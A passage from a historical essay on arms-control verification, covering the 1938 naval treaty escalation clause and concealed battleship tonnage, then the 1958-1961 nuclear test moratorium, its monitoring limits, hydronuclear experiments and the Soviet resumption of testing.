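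On 3 May Hull changed the American position and offered a limit of 45,000 tons, with the 16-inch gun limit unchanged. He called it the lowest figure he could accept. When the British tried again for less, he answered that they could have 45,000 tons or no limit at all. He added that he had agreed to set a limit largely because of the British arguments. So the consultations changed the outcome, even though the number came from a study of American needs.

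Britain, France and the United States signed the protocol on 30 June 1938, three months after the notices. Cooper told Parliament that the new 45,000-ton limit was higher than Britain had wanted, and that Britain would for the present build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped the other European powers would do the same (Hansard (1938)). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day, and the Soviet Union followed in July (Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938)). Italy joined on 2 December (UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938)). When an MP asked the government to approach Japan before everyone built 45,000-ton ships, the government replied that nothing would come of it (Hansard (1938)).

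### What the rivals had missed

*Yamato* and *Musashi* each displaced 72,000 tons at full load and carried nine 18.1-inch guns (HistoryNet). Their standard displacement, which leaves out fuel, was about 64,000 tons. The highest figure widely reported in 1938 was 46,000 tons, which was 11,000 over the old limit and little more than a third of the true excess of 29,000.

The size of the guns stayed secret for longer. The Japanese navy called them "special type 40 cm", which suggested a calibre just under 16 inches, but the true calibre was 46 cm. American naval intelligence in the Pacific kept its estimate at 16 inches until 1944, when a prisoner captured on Saipan explained the name by repeating Japanese sailors' jokes about it (NavWeaps).

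Partial intelligence was enough to establish that a non-party's ship exceeded 35,000 tons, the test under Article 25, because both the estimate of 43,000 tons and the true figure were above that limit. But the parties also had to decide how far to depart from the limit, and for that they needed to know the ship's size. A ceiling of 45,000 tons would roughly have matched the rumoured ship but was about 19,000 tons below the real one.

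The mistake may not have mattered much. The American figure did not depend on the estimate of Japan's ships, and the Panama Canal also constrained American designs. Justin Pyke's thesis *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* finds that American assessments of Japanese technology before the war were flawed, but that assessments of Japan's weak industrial and strategic position were highly accurate. The latter mattered more because the Americans planned for a long war of attrition. Such an error would matter more in a contest that a single superior weapon could decide.

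The reports also erred in the other direction, since Japan never built the pocket battleships that had worried the American experts in February. If the parties had escalated in cruisers on that evidence, they would have been responding to ships that did not exist. They escalated only in battleships, partly because the British Admiralty did not want to consider other types for the time being.

### Excess tonnage in Germany and Italy

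While the treaty powers were watching Japan, two European navies were building battleships well above their declared weight. In July 1936 Germany told Britain that the future *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons. Weapons and Warfare reports that Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, had asked for 45,000 tons. The finished ship displaced about 41,700 tons standard. Italy had laid down two *Littorio*-class battleships in 1934 as 35,000-ton ships, but they displaced about 40,700 tons each.

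| Battleship | Weight declared or reported before the war (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 43,000–46,000, from rumours | 64,000 |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000, declared | 41,700 |
| *Littorio* (Italy) | 35,000, declared | 40,700 |

A careful reader of the German figures might have suspected that *Bismarck* weighed more than the declared 35,000 tons. The ship was about 792 feet long at the waterline, and with the declared beam and draught, the rough formula for a ship's weight gives about 38,200 tons. But the formula assumes that the hull fills 55% of the box around it, and a slimmer hull that filled 50% would have matched the declared weight. The true weight needed only about two and a half feet more draught than Germany declared.

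The Admiralty's chief designer noticed the ship's oddly broad beam and shallow draught, but wrongly concluded that Germany intended it for the Baltic, against the Russians. Some senior officers agreed, but others had doubts. Joseph Maiolo's 1996 article on the Admiralty's technical intelligence is titled "'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'".

In Italy's case, Britain had physical evidence. When the heavy cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff could tell that she was well over the 10,000 tons the 1922 treaty allowed. Britain did not use the discovery to escape any limit. An accusation would have risked Italy's accession to the new treaty, and Britain had no wish to copy the ship.

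Germany and Italy had already exceeded the 35,000-ton limit, but this released no one from it. France was still observing the limit on condition that no continental power exceeded it. The 1938 protocol then hid the problem by setting a new ceiling high enough to cover *Bismarck* and the *Littorio* class. Germany had given false figures and kept the benefit of the doubt, which Japan had lost by refusing to give any.

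### Adjustment or epitaph

Historians support two different judgements of the 1938 episode. *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?* (Maiolo, 2014) rejects the picture of a navy in retreat and stresses the Admiralty's efforts to hamper the rise of its rivals. In his book on the Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, Maiolo argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Hitler was far more rational than earlier studies suggested. On this view, the escape clauses were useful because they gave the remaining parties three months to talk, and Britain used the time to turn an American demand for complete freedom into a common ceiling that Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy later accepted.

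Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on Anglo-American naval rivalry and the treaties, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936. By that dating, limitation had already ended with Japan's walkout when the parties invoked Article 25, so invoking it could only acknowledge that limitation was over.

Hall's date fits the limits better. A ceiling restrains a navy only if the navy would otherwise have built larger ships, and there is little sign of that in 1938. The United States chose 45,000 tons for its own reasons, and Britain meant to stay below 40,000. Germany, which might have wanted larger ships, was not held back. Hitler denounced the 1935 naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, and in July Germany laid down a battleship designed for over 50,000 tons.

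But Japan's absence doesn't explain everything. Britain was prepared to respond to the same rumours with battleships of up to 42,000 tons, while the United States used its release to seek unlimited freedom. If Japan had been the only problem, the parties could have agreed on the smallest departure that met the reported threat, as Article 25 intended. The clause did give Britain a procedure for bargaining with its partners, and that part of the case for adjustment still holds, but it gave nobody a way to find out what Japan, Germany or Italy was building.

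Article 24, the treaty's war clause, ended the remaining naval limits. Britain and France went to war on 3 September 1939 and suspended their obligations. The French notice, dated 10 September and forwarded to Washington in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1939), gave the state of war with Germany as its reason. On 22 September Ambassador Bullitt told the French that the United States, though neutral, also intended to suspend the treaty because several other parties already had.

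## How the nuclear test moratorium was made, 1958–1960

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 without a signed agreement like the naval treaties, which had set out what was limited and how a party could leave. Each government announced its own halt, and the terms did not match. Even so, none of the three held another full nuclear test for almost three years.

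### Why both sides wanted a halt

The three powers set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). An American test in the Pacific in 1954 dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm spread around the world.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Chinese premier two reasons for stopping tests in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958). He wrote that tests were harming people's health and that an agreement would be easier to reach while only three countries had the bomb. Zhou is unlikely to have welcomed the second reason, since China had decided in the mid-1950s to build its own bomb. State Department analysts suspected that Moscow saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and as an excuse for refusing nuclear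 weapons to China.

Eisenhower cared about the United States' image. In 1954 he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether refining nuclear weapons further was worth the country's "moral isolation". Eisenhower also liked the idea of inspection because he wanted "qualified observers" inside a closed Soviet society.

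The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American weapons, opposed a halt to testing. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied what each side would lose. According to its findings, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958, and unlimited testing would eventually let the Soviet Union catch up. But the United States needed light warheads more than the Soviet Union did, and could improve them only by testing. The panel could not agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the country on balance. This uncertainty probably made restraint easier, because neither side could be sure that a halt would leave it worse off.

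Lewis Strauss, the commission's former chairman, protested to Eisenhower one last time in August 1958. Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

### Three declarations

The Soviet Union moved first, on 31 March 1958, when its parliament decreed an end to Soviet tests on condition that the other nuclear powers stopped too. If they continued, the Soviet government would be free to act as its security required. The Soviet Union had just finished an intense series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one that it had announced long before. Eisenhower complained in his reply, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), that the Soviet halt came "in bold headlines" and the condition "in small type".

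The Soviet condition for resuming tests was therefore almost certain to be met. By Khrushchev's count, the United States set off more than thirty explosions in the Pacific between 28 April and 26 July. The Soviet Union still waited until late September to test again.

Eisenhower also proposed in his letter that technicians from both sides study how to monitor a ban. They met at the Geneva Conference of Experts and concluded on 21 August that monitoring was feasible. The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He would extend the halt year by year if an inspection system was working and the powers were making progress on wider arms control.

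The length of the halt mattered because laboratories need time between test series. Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, records a suggestion of nine months and the objection that this would look like a pause until the next series was ready. In an interview that the Soviet mission to the United Nations circulated, Khrushchev called even a one-year halt meaningless, since a year was exactly the time needed to prepare new tests (Arkadev, 1958, *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*). He agreed to begin talks on 31 October, but only about a permanent ban. He also said that Western tests had already released the Soviet Union from its March decree.

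The American promise depended on the conduct of the Soviet Union, which had promised nothing in return. Britain made a similar promise after Eisenhower agreed to meet its request for information on weapon design. All three powers used the remaining weeks to test. In July, Eisenhower had been inclined to let the commission add any tests it really needed to its current series (Greene 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). The Soviet Union resumed testing with two very large explosions (Ogle 1985, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*), and the Americans ran a series in Nevada until 30 October.

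The American halt began the next day, and the Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. Moscow had said it would keep testing until it matched the number of Western tests since March, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Slight at Geneva* (1958). On 7 November Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He would continue the halt "for the time being", but would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop too. The Soviet Union held no more tests until 1961.

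Eisenhower's condition allowed him to resume testing but did not require it, and he had several reasons to wait. The talks were a week old, and the UN General Assembly had just urged the parties not to test while the talks lasted. Moscow was being blamed for its tests, and an American test would have shifted some of that blame to the United States. The United States also lost little by waiting, since it already had weapons of "every type in every yield", as Bethe told Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, on 18 November. The Soviet tests were also a mild breach, because Moscow had never accepted the one-year halt, had announced that it would go on testing, and had named a point at which it would stop.

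Overlooking the tests preserved the moratorium but changed its basis. After 7 November the United States refrained from testing as a matter of policy, which Eisenhower could reverse at any time.

### What the instruments could detect

The United States already had a network of stations around the Soviet Union that monitored for sound waves in the air, tremors in the ground and the radio pulse from an explosion, while aircraft collected radioactive debris. According to an Air Force report circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay 1958), the network would almost always detect and identify an explosion of 10 kilotons (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT) or more in the air or near the surface, but only 30% of those as small as 3 kilotons. It could also detect a 10-kiloton explosion deep underground, but could not tell it from an earthquake.

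Underground tests were the difficulty throughout. They leave no debris in the air, so monitors have only the tremor as evidence, and small earthquakes produce hundreds of similar tremors. To prove that a tremor came from a bomb, inspectors would have to go to the site, drill and find radioactive material.

The Geneva experts proposed 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. They expected these to detect atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Moscow wanted host countries to supply most of the staff and wanted a veto over visits.

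The estimate for underground tests relied largely on a single American explosion. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, in a series called Hardtack II, and the results suggested that underground tests would be much harder to monitor. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the confidence the experts had claimed at 5 kilotons now applied only at 20 kilotons and above. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests also raised its estimate of how many small earthquakes a monitor would have to sort through.

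| Monitoring system | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| American stations outside the Soviet Union, early 1958 | 10 kilotons | 10 kilotons, detected but not identified |
| Geneva experts' 170 posts, August 1958 | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons |
| The same posts after the Hardtack II data | 1 kiloton | 20 kilotons |

The White House published the gist of the new data on 5 January 1959. Dulles warned that Moscow would see the change as "a breach of faith", and the Soviet delegation refused to discuss the data, arguing that the experts' report was the only technical basis for the talks. John McCone, who now ran the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests. Dulles refused at first, because Moscow could then break off the talks and leave Washington with the blame. But in April Eisenhower proposed something close to McCone's plan, which would ban atmospheric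 tests first and underground tests later. Khrushchev rejected it, but he made a concession on the veto by suggesting that the powers agree in advance on a small number of inspections each year, which would not need a vote.

Soviet suspicion of the new data was partly justified. Burr and Montford relate that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that years passed before anyone found the mistake. The United States had asked the Soviet side to accept a lower estimate of the American ability to detect tests, which the Soviet side had no means to check.

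### The big hole

While the two sides argued about earthquakes, American scientists who doubted a ban found a way a cheater might hide a much larger test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and melts its surroundings, sending out a strong shock. Inside a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls too weakly to crush them, so much less of the energy becomes seismic waves, an effect called decoupling. Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had argued in 1958 that a tester could reduce the signal to a third or a tenth. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then developed the theory of the cavity, which became known as the "Latter hole".

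In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that testing in an underground cavity might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton test would then look like a half-kiloton explosion. According to the Air Force's counts, 1,715 earthquakes of at least that size occurred in the Soviet Union each year.

The theory had withstood severe scrutiny, but nobody had yet fired a nuclear device in such a cavity. A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher estimated that hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would require a hole of about a million cubic metres, at a cost of 2 to 4 million dollars. A sphere of that volume is about 125 metres across. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, hiding 100 kilotons would require a sphere about 270 metres across. John McCloy, an adviser on disarmament, thought the difficulties of building the hole "almost insurmountable".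 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote from Geneva in December that it would be much easier than people had thought.

Eisenhower concluded from Kistiakowsky's briefing that underground tests "appeared impossible to control". Whether he was right depends on how much certainty a ban needs. The Air Force report of 1958 expected 35 unidentified tremors a year of 5 kilotons or more in the Soviet Union and China, and about 300 of 1 kiloton or more. If inspectors made 20 visits a year, choosing at random among these tremors, they would reach a single hidden test 57% of the time at the 5-kiloton threshold and about 7% of the time at 1 kiloton. With 1,715 unidentified tremors, the chance would fall to about 1%.

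A weapons programme usually needs several tests, which gives inspectors more chances to visit a test site. If each of five tests has a 7% chance of a visit, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of the sites is 29%, though at 1% each it is still only about 6%. Inspectors would also not choose sites at random. The statistician John Tukey was working on ways to pick the most suspicious events, and intelligence reports could help, for instance by identifying large amounts of excavated earth. But inspectors could reach the right area and still not find proof, and Brown described the chance of a successful inspection as "very small".

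In the repeated game described earlier, about a one-in-nine chance per period of being caught is enough to deter a patient party from cheating. Some American officials reasoned similarly. Herter, who was willing to live with an "imperfect" system, reported in March 1959 that the president wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone called this a "new concept". His colleagues replied that officials had accepted from the beginning that the system would never catch everything. But senators who wanted an ironclad system would vote on any treaty.

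The Bethe panel's report had also cited an intelligence estimate that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and the risk of detection was reasonably high, it would probably denounce the halt openly and blame the West. The Soviet Union did nearly that in 1961, and better seismographs would not have prevented it.

### The promise loosens

The one-year American halt was due to end on 31 October 1959. In August, with the Geneva talks in recess and Khrushchev about to visit the United States, Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission and extended the halt to the end of December, as Time reported. Within days the Soviet government pledged, with no end date, not to resume tests unless the Western powers did.

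In November the Soviet Union finally agreed to discuss the Hardtack II data, but the talks failed. Brown reported that Soviet scientists privately accepted the American claims about decoupling but denied them in public sessions.

Eisenhower's cabinet had meanwhile discussed what to do when the extension ran out. *Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird* (1959) describes a meeting on 11 December at which Vice President Richard Nixon said the United States could resume underground testing, stop testing for a long time without inspection, or agree to a full ban with whatever inspection it could get. Nixon doubted that Eisenhower could announce new tests just after a goodwill tour. He and others added that the coming summit, the president's planned visit to Russia and the American election might each make it a bad time too. The halt could therefore continue despite the people who disliked it, because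 there was never a convenient time to end it. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told the meeting that he had no sign of Soviet tests.

On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that the halt would expire in two days. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would not do so without announcing its intention in advance. He set no notice period, so the United States could have announced its intention one day and tested the next. Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty had required a three-month wait.

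Only the United States had promised to give notice before resuming tests. In July 1960, U.S. officials worried that Moscow might leave the talks and declare its own moratorium. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the Soviet Union could then "test at will", while the United States would have to announce any activity. Part of this difference came from American openness, since the United States would have struggled to hide a large test series even without the promise.

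The negotiators came closest to a treaty in early 1960, with a plan based on what instruments could detect. In February the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests at high altitude, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. The parties would then do joint research to try to lower that threshold. The Soviet Union accepted in March, provided that the parties also stopped smaller underground tests during the research. Eisenhower agreed to a one-year moratorium on the smaller tests, against the advice of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

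The plan would have relied on inspection for the part of the ban that inspectors could police and on a promise alone for the rest. McCone objected to a commitment without controls. But the United States was already refraining from small tests without controls, and the plan would have added inspection for larger ones. The powers left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. The summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

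In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year without a veto, while the Americans and British wanted 20, or about one for every five unidentified events above the threshold. Three inspections would have covered about 3% of those events. If a country hid five tests, random inspections at the American rate would reach at least one of the sites 67% of the time, and at the Soviet rate 14%. The Soviet offer was weak, but it would have had some value as a deterrent to a government that feared exposure.

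### Experiments below one pound

None of these declarations defined a nuclear test. Moscow had decreed an end to tests of "atomic and hydrogen weapons", and Eisenhower had used similar words. Dulles (1958), in *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, had noted with approval that this wording left room for peaceful uses of nuclear power. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* described the American and British condition as a Soviet halt to explosions that the West's monitoring system could detect. This condition was practical, but it left unclear whether explosions too small to detect were also forbidden.

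In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, two scientists at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, reported that several weapons in the stockpile might not be "one-point safe". A weapon is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its conventional explosive at any single point produces no nuclear yield. Older bombs kept the nuclear material apart from the explosive until use, but newer, lighter designs often could not. The safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 was now in doubt, and the military restricted how crews handled them.

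The moratorium ruled out the obvious remedy, which was to redesign the weapons and test them, so Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments instead. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the scientists detonated the explosive around much less nuclear material than a bomb needs. They began with too little for a chain reaction and added small amounts from one shot to the next until they detected the start of one. They could then work out how the full weapon would behave in an accident.

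The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that the president understand what he was approving, because his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy". Eisenhower decided in September 1959 to go ahead. On 18 December McCone assured him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive, and Bradbury learned from a message dated 31 December that the president had approved the series as "not a nuclear weapon test". The first shot took place on 12 January 1960.

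Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, 50 to 100 feet underground, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. Most of the Los Alamos shots released the energy of a thousandth of a pound of TNT or less, and the largest, in June 1961, released that of four-tenths of a pound. The experiments identified the most serious dangers. The laboratory could install a safer design in one weapon at once because it had happened to test that design before the halt, but another weapon had to wait until full testing resumed.

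Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a test halt. They worked at Los Alamos and were writing when a test ban was again under discussion, but the two cases support their conclusion. Their account also supports a less gloomy reading, since the designers found the fault because the halt gave them time to study old results, and the military had put the weapons into service before anyone understood the weapons.

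Officials could fairly argue that the experiments complied with the halt. The Geneva experts did not expect to detect explosions smaller than one kiloton, even in the open air, and the experiments were limited to one pound, one two-millionth of that. The experiments could contribute almost nothing to advanced new designs, so they did not give the advantage that a halt was meant to deny. Eisenhower had also said publicly on 29 December that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue, although he did not explain what this covered.

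The timing of the safety experiments suggests that officials were less comfortable with them than the message of 31 December implies, and that some were unsure whether they counted as tests. At the cabinet meeting that month, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates reported that the president had approved the work, but that nobody knew how to handle the publicity without "serious propaganda danger" while the announced moratorium lasted. He wanted the experiments to start soon after 1 January, when the moratorium would have expired.

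Thorn and Westervelt propose calling an event a nuclear explosion only if its fission energy at least roughly matched that of high explosive, about one kilocalorie per gram. Even if the largest experiment had used only a kilogram of nuclear material, it would have released about 0.18 kilocalories per gram, well below that threshold. But they proposed this definition in 1987, when they already knew the results. A rule against any self-sustaining chain reaction would have forbidden a few of the 35 experiments. Governments went on arguing over very small tests for decades.

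The governments had not agreed on which experiments the moratorium allowed, so each judged its own conduct, and the Soviet Union could not see what Los Alamos was doing. Secrecy helped protect the halt, since Moscow had tied its pledge to Western tests and could have treated the experiments as a reason to resume testing. It also meant that nobody outside the American government could object to the one-pound limit or ask for the same allowance. Officials prepared a public statement in case they needed one. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the experiments until Kistiakowsky described them in his 1976 memoir.

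## Why nuclear testing resumed in 1961

After the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960, the halt in nuclear testing lasted another sixteen months without a treaty. The United States had declared itself free to test once it announced its intention to do so. The Soviet Union was still bound by its pledge of August 1959 to resume testing "only in the case of resumption of nuclear weapons tests by them" (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959), meaning the Western powers. The pledge did not say which Western powers, and France was preparing to explode its first bomb when the pledge was made.

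French officials announced the next day that France did not consider itself bound, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *French Bomb*. France tested in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more times by 25 April 1961, when it completed its first programme of atmospheric tests, according to a document in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation.

France was not a party to the testing halt, just as Japan was outside the naval limits after 1936. Article 21 of the 1930 naval treaty set out how members could respond to an outsider's warships, but the declarations of 1958 and 1959 had no such provision for an outsider's bombs. When France tested in February 1960, Moscow could have argued that a Western power's test had ended the Soviet pledge, but it kept to the halt for another eighteen months.

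### Demands to test

The Defense Department and the American weapons laboratories had wanted to resume testing since the halt began, and their case grew stronger as untested designs accumulated. By late 1961 the laboratories had about 30 new weapons waiting to be tested, according to TIME's *The Atom* (1961). A Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library.

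President John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, had campaigned for a test ban and promised not to resume even underground testing until he had exhausted diplomacy. But the Geneva talks went backwards that spring. The White House (1961) later complained that in March the Soviet Union had reversed its positions on key issues and refused to discuss Western concessions seriously. When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June, Khrushchev threatened to end Western access to Berlin and to go to war if anyone tried to stop him.

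### What the Panofsky panel could not tell

Kennedy asked a group of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to set out the technical questions relevant to resuming testing. The group included Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Tukey, along with Bradbury of Los Alamos and John Foster of Livermore. They gave Kennedy their preliminary findings on 21 July 1961.

The panel endorsed the detection estimates that James Fisk's group had produced in March. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* states that the American network had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet explosion of 5 kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere. The network could detect underground explosions above 5 to 10 kilotons with similar reliability but could not identify any of them as nuclear. It could detect almost nothing at altitudes above 30 to 50 kilometres. The group added that the Soviet Union could have tested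 secretly, but that intelligence did not support the claim that it had.

The Panofsky panel was more guarded. It wrote at the start of its summary that "we do not know" whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly since November 1958. Analysts had seen some suspicious activity, but work without nuclear tests could have explained it equally well. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* also gives the panel's view of what each side stood to gain.

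| United States | Soviet Union | Expected result in warhead technology |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | The United States keeps some superiority for some time |
| Halts | Tests secretly | The Soviet Union could take the lead after three to four years of extensive testing |
| Tests | Tests | Both reach about the same level fairly soon |

The repeated game described earlier assumes that each side prefers a joint halt to a joint race. If the panel was right, that assumption held for the United States but not for the Soviet Union, at least for warheads, because a halt kept the Soviet Union behind while a race would let it catch up. Even certain detection cannot deter a party that would rather race openly. Moscow therefore needed other reasons to hold back, such as fallout, world opinion, better relations with the West or the hope of keeping the bomb from other countries. By the summer of 1961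 several of these had weakened. France had the bomb, China was working on one, and relations with the West were at their worst in years.

The panel recommended neither testing nor continued restraint. It found that a long halt would slow American military progress, but that no particular test was urgent enough for a "reasonable delay" to be critical. Kennedy could therefore decide on political grounds.

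### One uncertainty, several policies

McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, had already used the Fisk group's findings to argue for a treaty. In the *Memorandum From the President's Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, he conceded that a determined evader could probably defeat the monitoring system, but argued that evasion would be difficult and expensive and that the risk was worth taking for a first step in arms control. He also warned that negotiating endlessly would mean accepting a ban without safeguards.

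Harold Brown, by then the Pentagon's head of research, agreed with the Panofsky panel that the evidence was inconclusive. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, he therefore thought it wise to assume that the Soviet Union might have been testing in secret. He wanted underground testing to resume as soon as it was politically expedient.

Brown and McCloy agreed on what the instruments could detect but disagreed about what restraint might lead to. McCloy expected a test ban to open the way to further agreements. Brown thought such agreements were now remote, and that this gave the Soviet Union more reason to cheat and made any cheating more dangerous. His assumption of Soviet cheating was a precaution rather than an inference, because evidence that fits cheating and compliance equally well should not change the odds of cheating.

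The National Security Council discussed the report on 8 August. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Panofsky stressed that a party could always conceal its tests with enough effort. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about how little the United States knew of Soviet weapons but did not oppose a reasonable delay. General Maxwell Taylor favoured testing because he thought technical progress mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. McCloy wanted to wait until 1962 because of the UN General Assembly.

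Kennedy concluded that the United States clearly should resume testing fairly soon. He added that the government would have to emphasise the panel's finding "if we cannot prove that the Soviet Union is not testing". No intelligence service could have proved that. Cordell Hull had faced a similar problem in 1938, when Japan's refusal to deny a report was treated as a reason to accept it, although in that case Japan had been asked.

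After the meeting Kennedy also let Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, run laboratory experiments that released up to one ton of TNT equivalent. Eisenhower's limit had been one pound, so Kennedy raised it about two-thousandfold without publicly changing the halt. Seaborg had argued that the Soviet Union might be defining a laboratory explosion much more loosely. McCloy's report that Khrushchev had said "it all depends on what you mean by testing" made this plausible.

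Washington still held back because the first country to resume testing would damage its standing in world opinion. In July, India had warned that any state that resumed testing would become "primarily responsible" for what followed, as Stevenson (1961) recalled in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*.

### Khrushchev's decision

On 21 June 1961, Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did. On 10 July, he summoned his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that Soviet tests would resume in the autumn. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued at the meeting that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

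According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only one who objected openly. He thought new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security, but he obeyed and managed the design of the largest bomb in the series. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that the scientists and the military had pressed him to resume. Both accounts could be true, since the others in the room may have wanted to resume testing.

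The Soviet government announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence learned of the announcement only shortly beforehand, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The statement accused the United States of being about to begin underground testing and mentioned designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The first explosion came about two days later, on 1 September.

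Khrushchev gave a fuller explanation on 6 September to Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he said that he had proposed a German peace treaty, the West had replied with threats of war, and he could only capitulate or show his strength. He also complained that people appealed to Moscow but not to the French, who were testing and had no plans to stop. He admitted that the tests had made Kennedy's position harder.

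### The series of autumn 1961

The Soviet Union exploded nuclear weapons several times a week until early November, mostly in the atmosphere. Counts of the tests vary. In November 1961 TIME reported 31, a figure the JFK Library still uses, but by February 1962 it wrote of "some 50". Foster, who had sat on the Panofsky panel, gave 45 shots in 65 days in his foreword to Ogle's history. The list that Russian ministries published in 1996 gives 59 for 1961.

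The early counts were low for at least two reasons. TIME explained that explosions came so close together that one air sample often carried debris from two or more of them. Some shots were also smaller than a kiloton, far below the size at which the Fisk group expected reliable detection. The Americans knew the series was under way, and their network could hardly miss a whole programme, but it could miss individual small tests. Foster's figure leaves out about a quarter of the tests on the Russian list.

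The counts of large shots are easier to reconcile. Foster counted 14 above a megaton. *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, by Bethe, Foster and colleagues, also lists 14, of which 12 were between 1.5 and 5 megatons, one was 25 and one was 58. American estimates of the largest, on 30 October, ranged from just over 50 to 63 megatons, while Soviet designers planned it for 50. The 25-megaton shot is probably the one Wellerstein puts at 12.5, since Bethe's group found nothing between 6 and 25. If so, the American estimate was twice the true yield.

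The largest bomb had a design yield of 100 megatons. Sakharov replaced its outer uranium with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. Khrushchev had announced the test in advance, and the UN had appealed to him to cancel it.

Most of the tests in the series were ordinary development work, though the bomb drew the attention. Bethe's group concluded that the tests should have given Soviet designers very solid knowledge of weapons between 1.5 and 5 megatons, and a choice of small fission weapons. Three of the larger shots appeared to be proof tests of designs from 1958, and at least two others tested modest but significant improvements on them. The group thought the Soviet Union would need still more tests to match American warheads in one low weight range. TIME summarized the findings in more alarming terms, describing the Soviet Union as catching up in many areas and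 ahead in some.

### The American response

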